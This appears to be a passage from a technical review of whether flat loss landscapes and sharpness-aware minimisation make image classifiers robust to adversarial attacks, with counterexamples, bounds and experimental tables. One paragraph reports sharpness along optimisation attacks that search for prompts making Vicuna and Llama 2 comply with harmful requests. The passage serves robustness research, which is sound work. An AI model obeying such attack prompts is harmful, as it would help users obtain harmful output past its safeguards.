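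The first experiment used 25-step PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.025, a fifth of the budget in Zhang and colleagues' main test. The unscaled ResNet-18 still classified 90.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under this attack. As the scaling factor grew, the rise in loss from the clean to the attacked image approached zero for most images. At a factor of 50, the loss stayed almost constant along the attack's path and then rose abruptly. Walter and colleagues call the flat stretch a basin. Basins tended to be wider where the clean image had a lower sharpness, though this correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100.

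Rescaling a network's scores can create flat basins in the loss, but it cannot protect against attacks. Suppose the score of the correct class leads by 3 and an attack reduces the lead by 1 at every step. The lead is 1 after two steps and $-1$ after four, and the loss rises from 0.31 to 1.31. If all scores are multiplied by 10, the loss is 0.00005 after two steps and 10 after four. The scaled network's loss is much flatter up to the boundary and much steeper beyond it, but both networks misclassify the input once the attack goes past the third step.

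The same reasoning explains the correlation between sharpness and basin width. When an image's correct class leads by a wide margin, its sharpness is low and it usually lies further from the decision boundary, so low sharpness can correlate with a wide basin without causing it.

A second test used ten-step PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The measured robust accuracy of the ResNet-18 rose from 0% without rescaling to 93% at a factor of 100. But when Walter and colleagues tested adversarial examples from the original network on the rescaled networks, all of them still worked. The gain came entirely from vanishing gradients, the same weakness of PGD that Croce and Hein exposed by multiplying a network's scores.

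SAM's gain cannot be only of this kind, because it persists under AutoAttack, so SAM must also move the decision boundary away from some images. The rescaling experiments hold the boundary fixed. They show that flatness can increase without making the model more robust, but they don't measure how much robustness SAM's kind of flatness brings.

Adversarial training provides similar evidence. Walter and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 adversarially at 8/255 and measured basins roughly 20 times as wide as the standard network's. Yet this far more robust network was slightly sharper as measured by the trace of the Hessian, which was about 1.0 compared with 0.6 for the standard network. They attribute the greater sharpness to the robust network's lower confidence.

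### Flat regions where the network is wrong

Walter and colleagues also ran ten steps of PGD at 8/255 on normally trained networks and computed the relative sharpness at every intermediate image. The sharpness rose steeply, then fell to almost zero, while the loss climbed and levelled off at a high value. They call the flat region at the end of the path the uncanny valley, because the loss has as little curvature there as around a correctly classified image, but the network is confident in the wrong class.

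*The Uncanny Valley* (2024), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, described the pattern. On CIFAR-10, sharpness peaked around the third attack step in all four architectures. On CIFAR-100, clean images already lay in fairly sharp regions, but the attacks again ended in very flat ones. A single step often left the image near the peak, so FGSM examples tend to lie in much sharper regions than PGD examples.

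This path follows from the table above. An attack starts at a confident correct prediction, crosses the boundary, where curvature is greatest, and continues to a confident wrong prediction. The formula contains no label, so low sharpness does not indicate whether a prediction is correct. Walter and colleagues also estimated the sharpness of four layers before the last one in the WideResNet-28-4, using 500 images, and found the same rise and fall.

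Their claim that gradients nearly vanish in these regions is true only of the loss computed for the class the network predicts. The attack raises, and their plots show, the loss computed with the correct label, and the slope of that loss is greatest in these regions. In the two-class example, the slope factor is about 100 times larger at a confident mistake than at a confident correct answer. The region resembles a hillside with a constant gradient, which is steep but has no curvature.

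SAM's penalty depends, to first order, on the slope of the loss. The loss is very steep at an adversarial example, so SAM would penalize the example heavily if it appeared in the training data, as adversarial examples do in adversarial training. But SAM trains only on clean images, and once the network fits them, the slope and curvature around them are already small.

Adversarial training moves the flat region where a network misclassifies inputs farther from the data, but does not remove it. In the 2024 paper, Walter and colleagues adversarially trained WideResNet-28-4 networks with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked them with 20 steps at 12/255. Networks trained at up to 3/255 behaved much like the standard one, except that sharpness peaked later in the attack. For networks trained at 6/255 or more, the attack stayed in sharp regions throughout. When the researchers increased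 the attack to 50 steps at 24/255, it reached flat regions in these networks too.

A simple threshold on relative sharpness can detect many attacks. It separated clean from attacked images with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Walter and colleagues treat this result as preliminary, and an attacker who knows the threshold could stop the attack as sharpness falls from its peak, at a value typical of clean images.

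Walter and colleagues found a weaker version of the pattern in three language models under attacks that search for a prompt that makes the model comply with a harmful request. For Vicuna, sharpness rose and then slowly fell over 100 iterations, but for Llama 2 it stayed comparatively high. Words are discrete, so these attacks cannot follow the gradient as closely as attacks on images can, and the researchers suspect that stronger attacks on language models would reach flatter regions.

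### The missing first-order term

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, accepts that relative sharpness is a valid upper bound on curvature but objects to the radius derived from it. Walter and colleagues drop the gradient term because the network is at a minimum. But training minimizes the average loss over the data, so only the average gradient is zero there. The gradients of individual examples can be large and cancel each other out.

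Under cross-entropy, an example's gradient is zero only if the network assigns a probability of exactly 1 to the correct class, which no finite weights achieve. If the gradient is not zero, the loss rises in proportion to a small change in the features, so a bound with only squared and cubed terms must be too low for small enough changes.

Opazo's counterexample uses three training examples with one feature each, all equal to 1. Two have label 1 and one has label 0. The classifier's only relevant weight is the difference $\beta$ between its two rows, which gives class 1 a probability of $1/(1+e^{-\beta x})$. The average loss is

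$$R(\beta) = \tfrac23\ln(1+e^{-\beta}) + \tfrac13\ln(1+e^{\beta}).$$

The loss is lowest when the predicted probability of class 1 equals that class's share of the labels, $2/3$, which gives $\beta = \ln 2$. At this minimum, the gradient with respect to $\beta$ is $-1/3$ for each example of class 1 and $2/3$ for the example of class 0. These gradients add up to zero, although none of them is zero.

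Now change the feature of one class 1 example from 1 to 0.99. Its loss rises by

$$\ln(1+2^{-0.99}) - \ln(1+2^{-1}) \approx 0.00232.$$

If the rows are 0 and $\ln 2$, the relative sharpness in the bound is $(\ln 2)^2 \times 1 \times \tfrac49 \approx 0.214$. The curvature term is 0.0000109 and the cubic term is less than 0.0000001, so the bound is about 0.000011. The actual rise in loss is more than 210 times larger. For a tolerated rise of 0.0001, the formula gives a certified radius of 0.0299, but the change of 0.01, well inside that radius, raises the loss by 23 times the tolerance. Keeping the gradient term would raise the bound to about 0.0033, which is above the actual rise.

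The example depends on contradictory labels, but the same problem could arise without them. A network that fits its training images almost perfectly has a small gradient on each of them. Attacks at test time, however, target new images. The network classifies many of these with less confidence, and the condition for a minimum does not constrain their gradients. How much the missing term matters for these images has to be measured.

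### The repaired bound and real networks

Opazo's replacement keeps the gradient. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and let $D$ be the largest distance between any two rows of $W$. For any feature change $e$,

$$\text{rise} \;\le\; \|e\|\,\|g\| + \frac{D^2}{8}\,\|e\|^2 .$$

The second term follows from a fact about variances. The curvature of the loss in a given direction equals the variance, over the predicted class probabilities, of how far each row points in that direction. Those values span a range of at most $D$, and a quantity with range $D$ has a variance of at most $D^2/4$. Expanding the loss to second order adds the factor of one half. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\tau$ gives the safe radius in feature space:

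$$\frac{2\tau}{\|g\| + \sqrt{\|g\|^2 + D^2\tau/2}}.$$

Dividing it by $K$, the stretch factor of the earlier layers, gives a radius for the input. In the counterexample, $\|g\| = 0.231$ and $D = \ln 2$. The repaired bound for a change of 0.01 is 0.002317, just above the actual rise of 0.002316. The safe radius for a tolerance of 0.0001 falls from 0.0299 to 0.0004.

Opazo compared the bounds using five CIFAR-10 ResNets and 2,048 test images, moving the last layer's features in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The table gives the size of the move relative to the features' length, and its last two columns are medians.

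| Relative feature change | Actual rise exceeds the curvature term | Gradient term ÷ curvature term | Repaired bound ÷ actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 100% | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 106 | 1.39 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.003 | 100% | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 0.01 | 98.3% | 1.06 | 38 |

The missing term dominates for small changes and is still as large as the curvature term at a change of 1%. With a tolerated rise of 0.1, the radius from curvature alone was unsafe for 24.4% of network-image pairs. The repaired bound held in every case but becomes very loose as the change grows.

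These measurements compare the actual rise with the curvature term alone, leaving out the cubic term. They show that curvature alone does not set a safe radius in real networks. The evidence against the full formula is the counterexample. The measurements also concern changes to features, and a 1% change is probably too small to alter many predictions.

Opazo found a second defect. Adding the same vector to every row of $W$ can make $\|W\|^2$ arbitrarily large without changing the probabilities, because all scores shift equally. Even the common convention of setting one class's row to zero doubles relative sharpness on average, compared with centring the rows around zero. Ordinary training seems to avoid most of this problem. In the five ResNets, relative sharpness was 10% to 12% above its centred value early in training and later approached that value.

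Neither defect affects the measurements of sharpness during attacks, since they do not rely on the radius, but the theory's account of flatness changes. The repaired bound depends on the slope at the image and a worst-case limit on curvature that is the same everywhere, not on the curvature at the image. A network is safe against small changes to an image if the loss has a gentle slope there. SAM also penalizes slope, but it penalizes the slope of the average loss over a batch, in which individual gradients cancel as they do in Opazo's three examples.

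### Flatness of the clean loss and of the adversarial loss

So far, flatness has meant how little the loss on clean images rises when the weights change. One can also attack the images first and then measure how much their loss rises when the weights change. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured both kinds of flatness on many adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, most of them ResNet-18s trained with perturbations of up to 8/255.

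They shifted the weights of every layer in random directions by up to half the norm of that layer's weights, ran a new PGD attack after each shift, and recorded how much the adversarial loss rose. This rise had a correlation of 0.85 with the adversarial loss on test images, so flatter networks tended to be more robust. The correlation was only 0.27 when they measured the rise in the clean loss.

Part of the stronger correlation may come from confidence. Doubling a network's scores roughly doubles both a large adversarial loss and how much that loss changes when the weights change. When Stutz and colleagues counted errors instead of measuring loss, the correlation was weaker but still visible. It was 0.54 for flatness of the adversarial loss at the worst nearby weights, which are the ones SAM's objective considers.

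The table compares five of their networks to show how much of their robustness flatness can explain. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at 8/255. The last column gives the average rise in adversarial loss at the end of training.

| Adversarial training | Robust accuracy, end of training | Robust accuracy, early stopping | Rise in adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 37.2 | 45.4 | 1.21 |
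| With Entropy-SGD | 41.4 | 43.1 | 0.28 |
| With weight clipping | 43.5 | 43.5 | 0.41 |
| With AWP | 45.7 | 46.4 | 0.35 |
| With extra unlabelled images | 51.1 | 51.1 | 0.32 |

The Entropy-SGD optimizer searches for flat minima, weight clipping limits the size of each weight, and AWP, described earlier, perturbs weights and images together. All four additions made the adversarial loss much flatter and improved robust accuracy at the end of training. However, the flattest network was not the most robust, and the baseline, when stopped early, had higher robust accuracy than the networks with Entropy-SGD and weight clipping. Stutz and colleagues conclude that flatness helps mainly with robust overfitting (the loss of robustness on new images late in adversarial training) and with the gap in robustness between training and test images. Their evidence covers only adversarially trained networks,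 so it does not show that flatness can replace adversarial training.

### A path along which the loss stays flat and robustness collapses

Attacking the training images does not guarantee a useful loss either. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied the sudden collapse that Wong and colleagues observed in single-step adversarial training. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255 and every 100 batches saved both the current weights and a running average of past weights.

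Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept a robust accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, with a new single-step attack at every point:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar w + \alpha\,(w - \bar w), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Pan did this for twelve pairs of weights, six from before the collapse and six from after. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level on every path. On the six paths that ended in collapsed weights, accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, mostly in the last part of the path.

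Training cannot correct a weight change that hardly affects its loss, and Pan suggests that the last layer allows such changes. If the weights change so that the correct class leads by more on every training image, no prediction changes and the loss has almost no gradient left, but short attacks stall in the flat region. This matches what happened next in the experiment, when accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD broke the network. Pan presents the explanation as a sketch. The measured effect disappeared unless the statistics of the normalization layers were recomputed for the averaged weights.

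### What this means for SAM

Pan's training loss was computed on images altered by a weak attack. SAM flattens a loss computed only on clean images, so it has even less direct influence on the model's behavior away from those images.

In the earlier example of two pixels that share a weight $k$, let the output be $f = 1 + k(x_1 - x_2)$, where a positive output is correct. If both pixels are equal in every training image, the clean loss does not depend on $k$, and SAM's update for $k$ is zero. An attacker who lowers the first pixel by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1 changes the output to $1 - 0.2k$. The prediction stays correct if $k = 1$, since the output is 0.8, but is wrong if $k = 10$, since the output is $-1$. Adversarial training would reduce $k$ because the adversarial loss depends on it.

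SAM can partly constrain weights like $k$ because real images vary. The gradient for $k$ is proportional to $x_1 - x_2$, so SAM's effect on $k$ depends on how much clean images vary in the direction of the attack. A flat clean loss constrains the network least in directions where natural images vary little, and adversarial changes often lie in those directions.

The argument is consistent with SAM's lead on CIFAR-10 shrinking rapidly once the $\ell_\infty$ budget passes 1/255, but it does not predict the rate, because the bounds are too loose and none of these experiments included a SAM network. Applying Stutz and colleagues' measure to SAM and SGD networks with attacks of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 would show whether SAM also flattens the adversarial loss and at what budget the effect ends. Both networks' scores should first be adjusted to the same average confidence, because a difference in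 confidence could otherwise be mistaken for a difference in flatness.
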